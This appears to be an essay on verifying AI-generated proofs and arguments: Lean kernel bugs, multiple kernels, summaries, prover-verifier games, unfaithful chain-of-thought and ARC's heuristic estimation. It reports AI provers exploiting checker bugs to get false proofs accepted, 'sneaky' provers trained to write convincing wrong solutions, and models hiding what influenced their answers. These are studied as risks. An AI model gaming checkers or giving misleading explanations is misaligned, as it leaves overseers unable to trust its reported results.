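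An honest mathematician would probably never have run into either of the July bugs. Lean's outer layers catch the nonsensical expression in the Collatz disproof, so a prover has to bypass them and send the definition straight to the kernel. But AI systems rewarded for getting proofs accepted can find such routes without anyone intending it. In 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, relied on an old Lean bug that left a gap in the proof without a warning. Listing the axioms those proofs used would have exposed the gaps.

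### Checking with several kernels

People can run a proof through several kernels that different programmers wrote independently. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean FRO listed the official kernel in C++, two others in Rust and one in Lean itself. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug, and the developers know where to look. Writing a new kernel also helps find bugs, because its author has to go through every rule again. In 2025, Mario Carneiro found a bug in the official kernel while working on lean4lean, the version in Lean.

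If two kernels have unrelated bugs, they will hardly ever accept the same bad proof by accident. But a dishonest prover can look for a bug in each kernel and write a single proof that exploits both.

Kumar's disproof did that. It also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the part of the definition that the official kernel skipped, but a separate bug made it accept the expression hidden there. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it, but a week-old copy did. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over the official handling of these definitions.

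Lean FRO has since turned the bug into a public test. According to *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 programs now reject the false proof. One of the two that accept it is an older official kernel, and the other appears to read the file without checking it. Some of the 15 seem to be related, judging by names such as nanoda, still-nanoda and sokonanoda, so they probably provide fewer than 15 independent checks. Lean FRO also plans to make rechecking routine. Its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 includes a single command that runs a proof through every kernel shipped with Lean.

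Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* criticises how much Lean puts in its kernel, but concedes that Isabelle and other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. HOL Light, by contrast, builds complicated definitions from simpler ones outside its kernel, so a mistake there can't create a false theorem. A smaller kernel is easier for people to read, but it may make the system slower or less convenient.

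Checking a proof in a different proof assistant gives more independence than adding another Lean kernel, because even the logical rules differ. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when maps built from polynomials can be reversed. A Lean check appeared the same day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They had to write the statement again in another language, which also gives some protection against a mistranslation. Running more Lean kernels on the same file gives no such protection, and all of them would accept Weber's version of Goldbach's conjecture.

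### A verified program with two bugs

Software developers use proof assistants to prove that programs work. Early in 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified *lean-zip*, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. De Moura (2026), in the talk *Lean*, presented it as proved "For every possible input". One of its main theorems is that compressing a file of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

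The guarantee is useful but leaves a lot out. A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens when someone tries to decompress a damaged or malicious file.

Gopinathan tested the program a few months before he reported the kernel bug, and describes the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). He removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the tests, a version of Claude, wouldn't know that the code was verified and give up early. The agent used fuzzing, feeding the program huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether any made it crash. After about 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code.

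It did find two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. This part used the content size listed in an archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To reserve n bytes of memory, the runtime added 24 to n. If n was the largest number the computer could store, the total wrapped around to 23, and the program could write far more data than the reserved space could hold.

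Verification seems to have worked very well where the agents applied it. The archive bug can be fixed by stating what the parser should do and proving that it does so. The runtime bug is harder to guard against, because the proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct. Users of a verified program therefore need to know which parts the theorems cover, but few are likely to read the theorems to find out.

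### Standards for claimed solutions

Lean has become a common way to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) compares its role in the recent Navier–Stokes papers to that of a time-stamp. Anyone can now ask an AI system for a Lean proof of a famous conjecture, and others then have to decide whether to take the proof seriously.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* sets out what to ask for in a Lean proof. The code must be a complete project that compiles without errors, and the build must include the file with the main theorem. The proof may use only the three standard axioms. The work must also prove what its author claims, which is the only requirement a computer can't check.

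Jason Rute thought this was not enough for important or disputed results. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, he called for *challenge files*, in which trusted people state an open problem in Lean and leave the proof blank. Everyone who claims a solution then has to prove the same statement, and a tool such as comparator can confirm that they haven't changed it. Experts need to check each challenge file only once, however many proofs people submit. But the file can be wrong, and many open problems need definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. One collection of challenges included more than 4,000 lines of extra Lean code to supply what was missing.

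Another participant, Boris Alexeev, thought that wrong statements were the biggest problem when everyone is honest, and admitted that he had unknowingly posted proofs that relied on the compiler. Timothy Chow pointed out that famous conjectures are the easier case. If a preprint includes a Lean proof of an obscure lemma, an ordinary referee will find it very hard to tell whether the Lean version of the lemma matches the one in the text. He also thought that checkers should decide whom they are defending against, since a government with almost unlimited resources is a very different opponent from an AI model that happens to exploit bugs.

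According to Lean FRO, Kim Morrison launched Palomar, a public registry of mathematical results verified in Lean, in August 2026. Each entry contains the exact statement of the result, the libraries it depends on and comments from reviewers. A mathematician who wants to use a result can read these instead of the code, but then relies partly on the reviewers' judgement.

### A physics argument with its assumptions listed

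Most results in theoretical physics have no rigorous proof to translate into a form a machine can check. In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten worked out exactly how a simplified relative of the theory of nuclear forces behaves at low energies. Physicists trust their solution, but mathematicians would have to construct the theory before they could derive the solution rigorously, and constructing it would be a sizeable part of one of the Millennium Prize problems.

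A project in July 2026 formalised the argument for the Seiberg–Witten solution in Lean. The researchers wrote the argument's physical assumptions as a short list of named postulates, and Lean checked that the solution follows from them. Lean can also list the postulates that any result depends on, just as it lists axioms. A physicist who can't read the proof can still judge whether each postulate is reasonable. So far, the project covers only the simplest version of the theory in full and has just an outline of the general one.

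The kernel can't check whether the postulates are true or whether they contradict each other. If they contradict each other, the derivation is as worthless as the toy theorem about numbers greater than 5 and less than 3. The researchers therefore had outsiders review the list and compared the results with independent numerical calculations, which would probably have exposed a serious error. A dishonest prover could also write a postulate that already contains most of the conclusion. The proof would be short and correct but would add very little, and only someone who understands the physics is likely to notice.

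## Summaries and explanations in place of the full argument

Software can check a formal proof, but most long arguments don't have one. Most people who rely on these arguments have read only an abstract, an introduction or a colleague's account. Even for machine-checked mathematics, *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) predicts that readable accounts will need as much support as the proofs, because libraries that AI agents maintain grow faster than anyone can read them. A good account gives the claim, the plan of the argument and the results it depends on most. Such an account can save a reader months, but it is weak evidence that the argument is right.

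Suppose the prover summarises the 1,000-step argument in one page of 40 sentences, each covering 25 steps on average. Steps 601 to 625 become "A standard estimate shows that the error stays small." Even if step 612 is false, because the estimate needs a condition that nobody has established, the page will contain the same sentence, since an honest prover doesn't know about the mistake and a dishonest one won't mention it. A checker who gave the argument a 37 per cent chance of having no false step before reading the page should therefore give it the same chance afterwards.

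The page is more useful for judging the plan. If a proof about all whole numbers deals with the even ones and the page doesn't mention the odd ones, a reader may notice within a minute, while a thousand people who each check one step could all miss it. But the page has to be well written. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), AI-generated texts frequently lack the overview that would let a reader decide whether an argument is worth their time. They can also be "too slickly written", with routine and difficult steps looking equally easy, so a reader can't tell which steps need an hour and which need a few seconds.

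### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3, an early language model, to summarise whole novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) report in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that people took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Having someone read the book every time the team wanted a summary written or judged would have been far too slow.

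A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised 10 to 13 of those summaries together, and continued until only one was left, usually after four rounds. The team trained the model on example summaries written by people and on people's comparisons between pairs of its own summaries. People judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which was either a passage from the book or a group of earlier summaries. One such task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed for a whole book.

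For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15 per cent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than human summaries, and many read like lists of events. The ratings for whole books were significantly lower than the ratings at any single level of the process, because the final summary contains the mistakes from every level.

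Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A judge one level up sees this summary instead of the passage, and would correctly rate a sentence about the proposal as accurate to the summary. The final summary can therefore be wrong even if every judgement above the mistake is right.

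Omissions are harder to notice because they leave no sentence to question. If each round of summarising keeps an important detail 80 per cent of the time, the detail survives four rounds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Some details are very unlikely to survive. A novel may show growing resentment through many small incidents, each too minor for a chapter summary. Similarly, an argument might introduce an assumption in passing in step 40 and use it in step 612, and neither step may look important enough to mention.

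The argument's 1,000 steps could be summarized in groups of ten, giving 100 summaries, which could be condensed the same way into ten and then one. If people compared each of the 111 summaries with the text it summarizes, they would have good reason to think that the final one reports the argument accurately. But an accurate summary of a false step is also false, so somebody would still have to judge the steps themselves.

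Newer models can read much more text at once, which reduces the loss of context but doesn't remove the errors. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) sorted the faithfulness errors in book-length summaries and found that 95 per cent were content that did not appear in the source, while the other 5 per cent distorted content that did. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that summaries from most of the models it tested became less accurate towards the end, especially when the summaries were longer. This is a problem for arguments because the end of a summary usually covers how the steps combine.

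One remedy is to bring passages from the source back in when merging summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) reports that merging from source passages alone can make the result too specific and miss the broader picture, while keeping the intermediate summaries preserves coverage. Current models probably do better than those it tested. Anyone can judge whether a summary is coherent by reading it, as *FABLES* (2024) points out, but judging whether it is faithful means going back to the source. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) considers this far harder for a book than for shorter texts, both for people and for software.

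### Training a model to write solutions people can check

Another approach is to make the argument itself easier to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call reasoning *legible* when it is clear and easy to check. They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model became much more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

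To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues used a *prover-verifier game*. A large model plays the prover, and a model with about a thousandth of its computing power plays the verifier, which scores how convincing each solution is. The team randomly tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. They reward a helpful prover for convincing correct solutions and a sneaky one for convincing wrong ones. After each round, they use an answer key to train a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, so tricks that worked before tend to stop working.

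In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that 9 × 5 = 36. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 15 × 5 = 75. This arithmetic is all correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by going back to the question.

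By the end of training, the helpful prover gave more correct answers than the original model, and people could judge its solutions as well as they judged the original model's. But its accuracy improved only half as much as that of a model rewarded for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

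Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The team also trained new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers, and some of the larger verifiers resisted them for all 8,000 training steps. This is encouraging, but failing to find convincing false solutions is much weaker than a soundness guarantee. The method also needs an answer key during training, and nobody has shown that it would help people check an argument with 1,000 steps rather than a handful.

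One way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver for accuracy alone, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check. The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right, and 56.9 per cent of the translated solutions were correct. A single prover trained with their version of the older method got only 22.3 per cent right, though they think some of that gap may have come from not letting it reason before writing its proof.

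Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call their translator "faithful" if it gives the same final answer as the solver, even if its argument is different. In their analysis of the game, the translator has to argue for the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, so a reader depends on the verifier to catch the error.

Shorter solutions aren't necessarily more legible. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), small models tried to finish solutions begun by 12 larger ones. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and fairly concise, but its solutions were the second least useful to the small models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, wrote wordy and repetitive solutions that were the most useful. Overall, the solutions of more accurate models tended to help slightly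 less. In mathematics and logic, how much a model's solutions helped also partly predicted whether weak models could verify them, but it was a weaker predictor when the answer depended on facts.

### Convincing wrong explanations

An easy explanation can make people worse at judging a claim. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half the claims were true. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw the claim with an explanation that ChatGPT generated from the same paragraphs. ChatGPT was right about 78 per cent of the claims.

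| What people saw | Right about all claims | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Explanations did well in the first column of results, and people needed about one minute per claim with them, compared with two and a half with the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had seen nothing. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and often said the explanations looked convincing because they quoted the sources, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

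The last column matters most for soundness, because a dishonest prover would give a wrong explanation every time. Readers would then be right only about a third of the time, even though their average accuracy in the study was high. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A better model would be wrong less often, but its wrong explanations would probably be harder to spot.

### Stated reasons and real ones

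A model's explanation may also fail to describe how the model reached its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who added cues to questions, such as a suggestion that a wrong answer was right. The cues changed models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their step-by-step reasoning.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed a model's written reasoning, for instance by adding mistakes, and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is added, the model probably wasn't relying on what it had written. Models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

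Models trained specifically to reason do better. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three such models acknowledged the influence of cues much more reliably than ordinary models did, but the tasks were artificial and covered only this kind of honesty. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time, and concluded that reasoning models are more faithful but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that models can also seem faithful while leaving out an important factor.

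How a model reached its answer matters very little to a checker if the explanation is a valid proof, because a valid proof supports its conclusion regardless. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask whether a person can check what the explanation contains, and set aside how the model found the answer. The model's actual reasons matter much more for advice that nobody can test, such as a recommendation to merge two hospitals. The reader may accept the conclusion because the stated reasons seem sensible, and would want to know if the real reason was something else.

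### Making a summary checkable

The simplest improvement is to link each sentence of a summary to the text that supports it. This would help with the 95 per cent of errors in which the summary adds content that isn't in the source, because the writer would have no passage to link to. Links can also help readers catch misreported sources. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes Lanham and colleagues as finding that larger models were generally more faithful, but Lanham and colleagues report the opposite in their abstract. A reader who follows the reference can discover this in a minute.

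Somebody has to follow the links, though. Si and colleagues also gave people ChatGPT's explanation and the Wikipedia paragraphs, with citations linking the two. People were no more accurate than with the paragraphs alone. Readers also can't use links to find what a summary leaves out or to confirm that the supporting text is correct.

In the running example, with summaries in groups of ten, a reader can start at the final page and read ten summaries, then the ten summaries under one of those, then the ten steps under one of those, which is only 30 short texts. But a reader who chooses the path at random reaches step 612 only once in 100 tries, so this is still a spot check. The check is much more effective if an opponent chooses the path.

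A *dependency graph* shows each lemma, or intermediate result, as a point, with an arrow to every result that uses it. Software can draw the graph directly from a formal proof, so the reader doesn't have to trust the prover's description of it. If the graph shows that 300 later steps rely on step 612 and only two on step 87, the reader can use that to decide where to spend an hour. The graph does not show whether step 612 is true. In a formal proof the kernel checks that, but in a prose argument the reader has to check it.

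These graphs are easiest to use when much of a proof depends on a few lemmas, and AI-written proofs tend not to be structured this way. A lemma shortens a proof because its author can prove it once and use it many times. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, estimates that AI-written formal proofs achieve 31 per cent of the shortening available to them, compared with 73 per cent in Mathlib. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs cite results from about 29 per cent further back, and tend to rebuild things from foundations instead of citing well-known theorems. Both studies measured the structure of proofs, so we can only guess how much harder the AI-written ones are for people to read.

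The statement and definitions of a formal theorem are the best kind of summary, since the kernel has checked that the proof supports exactly that statement. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that people would have to read 0.263 per cent of the code in ten Lean proofs that OpenAI released, or about 57 kilobytes out of more than 21 megabytes. However, the files did not use Mathlib's definitions of the main concepts. They contained 218 definitions of their own, and a reader has to compare each one with its usual meaning. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the field had done so.

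Readers can also test a summary with questions. Wu and colleagues gave a question-answering model their summaries in place of the books. It did better with the longer summaries one level down than with the final one, and the best system that searched the full text did better still. The questions came from Wikipedia's plot summaries, so they covered the sort of thing a summary is likely to include. A similar test of a long argument would probably not cover a detail such as step 612.

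The questions can also be wrong. For the reading experiments in *GenLimitLib* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and other models wrote multiple-choice questions about mathematical papers. GPT-6 Astra also audited the questions and threw out 206 as incorrect.

A reader learns more by asking for something they can verify independently. If the argument proves a formula for every whole number n, the reader can ask for the steps with n = 3 written out and compare the result with a direct calculation. That would expose a step that fails when n = 3, but not one that fails only for very large n. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a request for clarification doesn't count as evidence, even if the answer is satisfying.

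Finally, a rival can write its own account of the same argument. If the rival writes "Step 612 needs a condition that the argument never establishes", the reader knows which step to examine. Some evidence suggests that this helps. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms.

Si and colleagues tested a version in which ChatGPT argued both for and against each claim. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. Against it, ChatGPT argued partly that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". Seeing both sides made people less likely to accept wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate than people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs.

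A rival can also invent objections, so a reader has to check them against the original, as *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) insists. Two accounts may agree because both writers missed the same thing, especially if the writers are similar models.

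## Heuristics for judging an argument without reading it

AI systems can produce arguments faster than people can read even one-page summaries of them, so people need quick ways to decide which arguments deserve their time. They call these *heuristics*, but the word has several meanings. It can mean an outward sign of trouble, such as a proof of a famous theorem that cites no earlier work. A *heuristic argument* estimates whether a claim is true without proving it. A heuristic can also be a rule that people draw from cases somebody has checked and apply to new ones. All of these save a lot of reading, but a prover who knows which heuristic the checker uses can often get around it.

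### Signs that a claimed proof is wrong

In January 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* how anyone could decide in ten minutes whether a solution to a famous problem is worth reading. A paper had just claimed a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Three people told him that the paper looked good, but it contained an error and its author withdrew it. Aaronson admits that the author's identity matters, but his signs depend only on the text.

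Several signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong concern presentation. The paper isn't written in TeX, the typesetting program most mathematicians use, or it cites no earlier work, defines things every expert knows, or dwells on philosophical implications. Aaronson thought the TeX test alone caught at least 60 per cent of wrong breakthroughs. These signs work mainly for papers by people outside the field. They are much less useful for papers by AI systems, because these systems can write perfect TeX and tend to rebuild standard material even in correct proofs.

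Probably the most useful check on the argument itself is whether it would also prove something false. The rule in the Collatz conjecture, for example, is to halve even numbers, and to triple odd numbers and add one. If we subtract one instead, the conjecture is false, because 5 goes to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5 without reaching 1. So if every step of a claimed proof would work equally well with a minus sign, at least one step is wrong, and we can reject the proof without knowing which.

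Aaronson's example is 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions when each can be met in any of three ways. Most specialists believe it has no fast solution. 2SAT, which allows two ways per condition, has a fast solution, so a proof that 3SAT is hard must not also work for 2SAT. A commenter on Aaronson's post recalled an author whose proof failed this test. The author replied that a crucial lemma was false for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. This reasoning is circular because it relies on 3SAT having no fast algorithm, which the proof was meant to show.

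Vinay Deolalikar claimed to have proved that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. His proof had a similar fault. It relied on the structure of a problem's solutions, but as *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010) explains, that structure can't be used to separate hard problems of this kind from much easier ones. Researchers found this fault within days, but they had to study the paper to find it.

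A checker who can't follow a 1,000-step proof of the Collatz conjecture can ask the prover which step fails when 3n + 1 is replaced with 3n − 1. If no step fails, the proof is wrong, because the same steps would prove the 3n − 1 version, which is false. If the prover names step 612, the checker can read just that step to test the answer. A good answer rules out only this kind of mistake, and another step may still be false for a different reason.

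Aaronson also rejects papers that contradict a known impossibility result. He spent four months proving one such result, and it later let him dismiss a paper or two without reading them. Another useful check is whether the paper explains why earlier attempts failed. He took seriously a paper that gave a fast, guaranteed test for prime numbers, because he saw a new idea in it and a reason nobody had tried it before. A commenter thought the same paper failed three of his ten tests, so people need expertise to apply them. Aaronson warns that a paper can fail some of the tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong.

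Small cases are easier to check, but a long run of successes can mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but it gives 41 × 41 when n is 40. Mathematicians use tests like these as an initial screen, according to *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011), which appeared soon after Gerhard Opfer announced a proof of the Collatz conjecture that turned out to be unsound.

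### How much one sign should change our minds

Suppose that 5 per cent of claimed solutions to famous problems are right. Suppose also that 70 per cent of the wrong papers don't explain why earlier attempts failed, compared with 10 per cent of the right ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a paper without an explanation is right:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.7 per cent.

The table shows the same calculation for 2,000 papers. In the last row, provers have learned to add an explanation, so only 12 per cent of wrong papers lack one.

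| Does the paper explain why earlier attempts failed? | Right papers | Wrong papers | Chance that such a paper is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 1,330 | 0.7% |
| Yes | 90 | 570 | 14% |
| Yes, after provers have learned to add an explanation | 90 | 1,672 | 5% |

At first, this test is good for rejecting papers but gives a much weaker reason to believe one. Once provers write to satisfy it, a paper that passes is hardly more likely to be right than one nobody has looked at. An AI system can easily add a plausible paragraph about earlier failures. It is harder to make a bad proof of the Collatz conjecture depend on the plus sign in 3n + 1, but a prover can make the text so complicated that a reader can't tell whether the proof depends on it.

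The starting figure of 5 per cent matters as much as the sign. Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man* reports that in 2017 Aaronson offered to bet $200,000 that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP by the mathematician Blum would turn out to be wrong. A long history of failed proofs can justify such confidence before anyone agrees on what the mistake is. But AI systems have since solved several famous problems, so the old failure rate is no longer a safe guide.

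Using several signs helps only if they provide separate evidence. In the table, an explanation is at first three times as common in right papers as in wrong ones. If a paper has five independent signs of this strength, its chance of being right rises from 5 to 93 per cent. If the five always occur together because they all reflect careful writing, the chance rises only to 14 per cent, as it would with one sign.

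### Estimating the answer instead of proving it

Mathematicians often assume independence deliberately, to guess at facts they can't prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), of the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), describe the rule behind these guesses in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we can estimate the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply the two probabilities to estimate the chance of both. We revise the estimate if we later notice a connection.

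Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for all x below a billion gives an estimate of about 2.59 million pairs.

But whether x is prime affects how likely x + 2 is to be prime. Every prime except 2 is odd, so if x is prime, x + 2 is almost always odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance of not being a multiple of 3, and we multiply the estimate by (1/2) ÷ (2/3), or 3/4. Larger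 primes make smaller corrections.

| Connections included | Correction | Estimated pairs below a billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.59 million |
| Divisibility by 2 | × 2 | 5.19 million |
| Also by 3 | × 3/4 | 3.89 million |
| Also by 5 | × 15/16 | 3.65 million |
| Also by 7 | × 35/36 | 3.55 million |
| By all primes | – | 3.43 million |

The actual number is 3,424,506, and the last estimate is within 0.03 per cent of it. But including only divisibility by 2 changes the estimate from 24 per cent too low to 52 per cent too high, so a prover who wants a high estimate can truthfully mention only that primes above 2 are odd. Christiano and colleagues expect that valid arguments will sometimes make even an ideal reasoner's estimates worse, and that people who look for misleading arguments will usually find some.

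An estimate can also be completely wrong. The same reasoning gives 2.59 million pairs of primes that differ by 1, and implies that with probability 1 there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability was calculated as if there were no such connection between consecutive numbers, so it accounted only for bad luck.

A heuristic argument can be much shorter than a proof because it needs only the connections that people have noticed, while a proof must also rule out any others that could change the answer. When Christiano and colleagues wrote, nobody could prove even that there are infinitely many twin primes. They sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures, though they warn against taking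 the figure too seriously.

The checker loses soundness, which means that nothing limits how often a false claim gets through, especially if the prover chooses which connections to mention. The 37 per cent chance that all 1,000 steps in the running example are right is also a heuristic estimate, because it assumes that errors are independent.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a *heuristic estimator*, to do this kind of reasoning. It would take a claim and any number of arguments about it, return a best guess, and revise the guess whenever someone added an argument. They list properties it should have, such as giving the same guess when an argument is repeated, but when they wrote they knew of no estimator with all of them.

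### Do surprising facts always have a reason?

This approach works only if surprising facts have reasons. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has one. For instance, if 3s made up 11 per cent of the digits of pi instead of 10 per cent, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof.

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Consider circuits that scramble 30 bits reversibly, so that no two inputs give the same output. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. A random scrambling would send roughly 1,000 of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance of its sending none there is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. A circuit that sends none there probably has some special structure.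 For example, it might flip every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones.

Informally, the conjecture is that a fast program can check explanations of this property. The program accepts some reasonably short explanation for every circuit that has the property, but accepts no explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits. If that figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Claims that no solution exists, like the one about colouring 7,825 numbers, would then always have proofs of manageable length, which most specialists doubt.

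The remaining 1 per cent matters when the prover is dishonest. Some circuits leave the first ten bits alone and scramble the other 20 without any pattern. About 37 per cent of these should have the property by chance. The program must accept all of that 37 per cent, but their only known structure is the ten untouched bits, which the other 63 per cent share, so it will probably accept those too. Such circuits rarely turn up at random, but a dishonest prover can choose one.

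*refuting NCP*, a set of notes by a sceptic, suggests that the principle should hold for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not for everything. Jacob Hilton, who works on the conjecture, agrees that some coincidences need no reason. If we look at 1,000 possibilities that each have a 1 per cent chance, about ten should happen by chance. The principle is about coincidences that happen much more often than chance predicts.

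There is little evidence about the conjecture so far. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) generated some small circuits with the property, and Eric Neyman reports that the reason was obvious in each, but a reason could be much harder to find in a large circuit. ARC thinks the conjecture is probably impossible to prove even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC says it may change its research direction if the conjecture is false.

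### From explanations to estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use such explanations to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* reports that in 2025 ARC settled on a more concrete goal, to estimate a neural network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million trials in all.

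ARC has had the most success with random systems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that its method is more efficient than sampling for a standard type of wide network with random weights. Useful networks have trained weights, though, and in 2025 ARC had only partial results for a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained.

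*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's overview of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding a model's structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also largely set aside an older plan to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, because nobody there can yet explain how the plan would work.

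This research is still far from helping a person judge a long argument. ARC expects that an explanation of a network may be as long as the network and just as hard to read, so only a program could use it. The program also wouldn't need to verify the explanation, because ARC's own software would write it while monitoring the network's training. This approach therefore gives a checker no reason to believe an explanation from an untrusted prover.

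### Learning rules that people can read

AI systems already learn rules from examples, but usually in a form nobody can read. Paul Christiano proposed having them search for rules written in ordinary language, an idea known as *imitative generalisation* or "learning the prior". *notes on learning the prior* explains his worry that a model trained in the ordinary way, on questions people can check, may answer other questions with whatever would look best to people.

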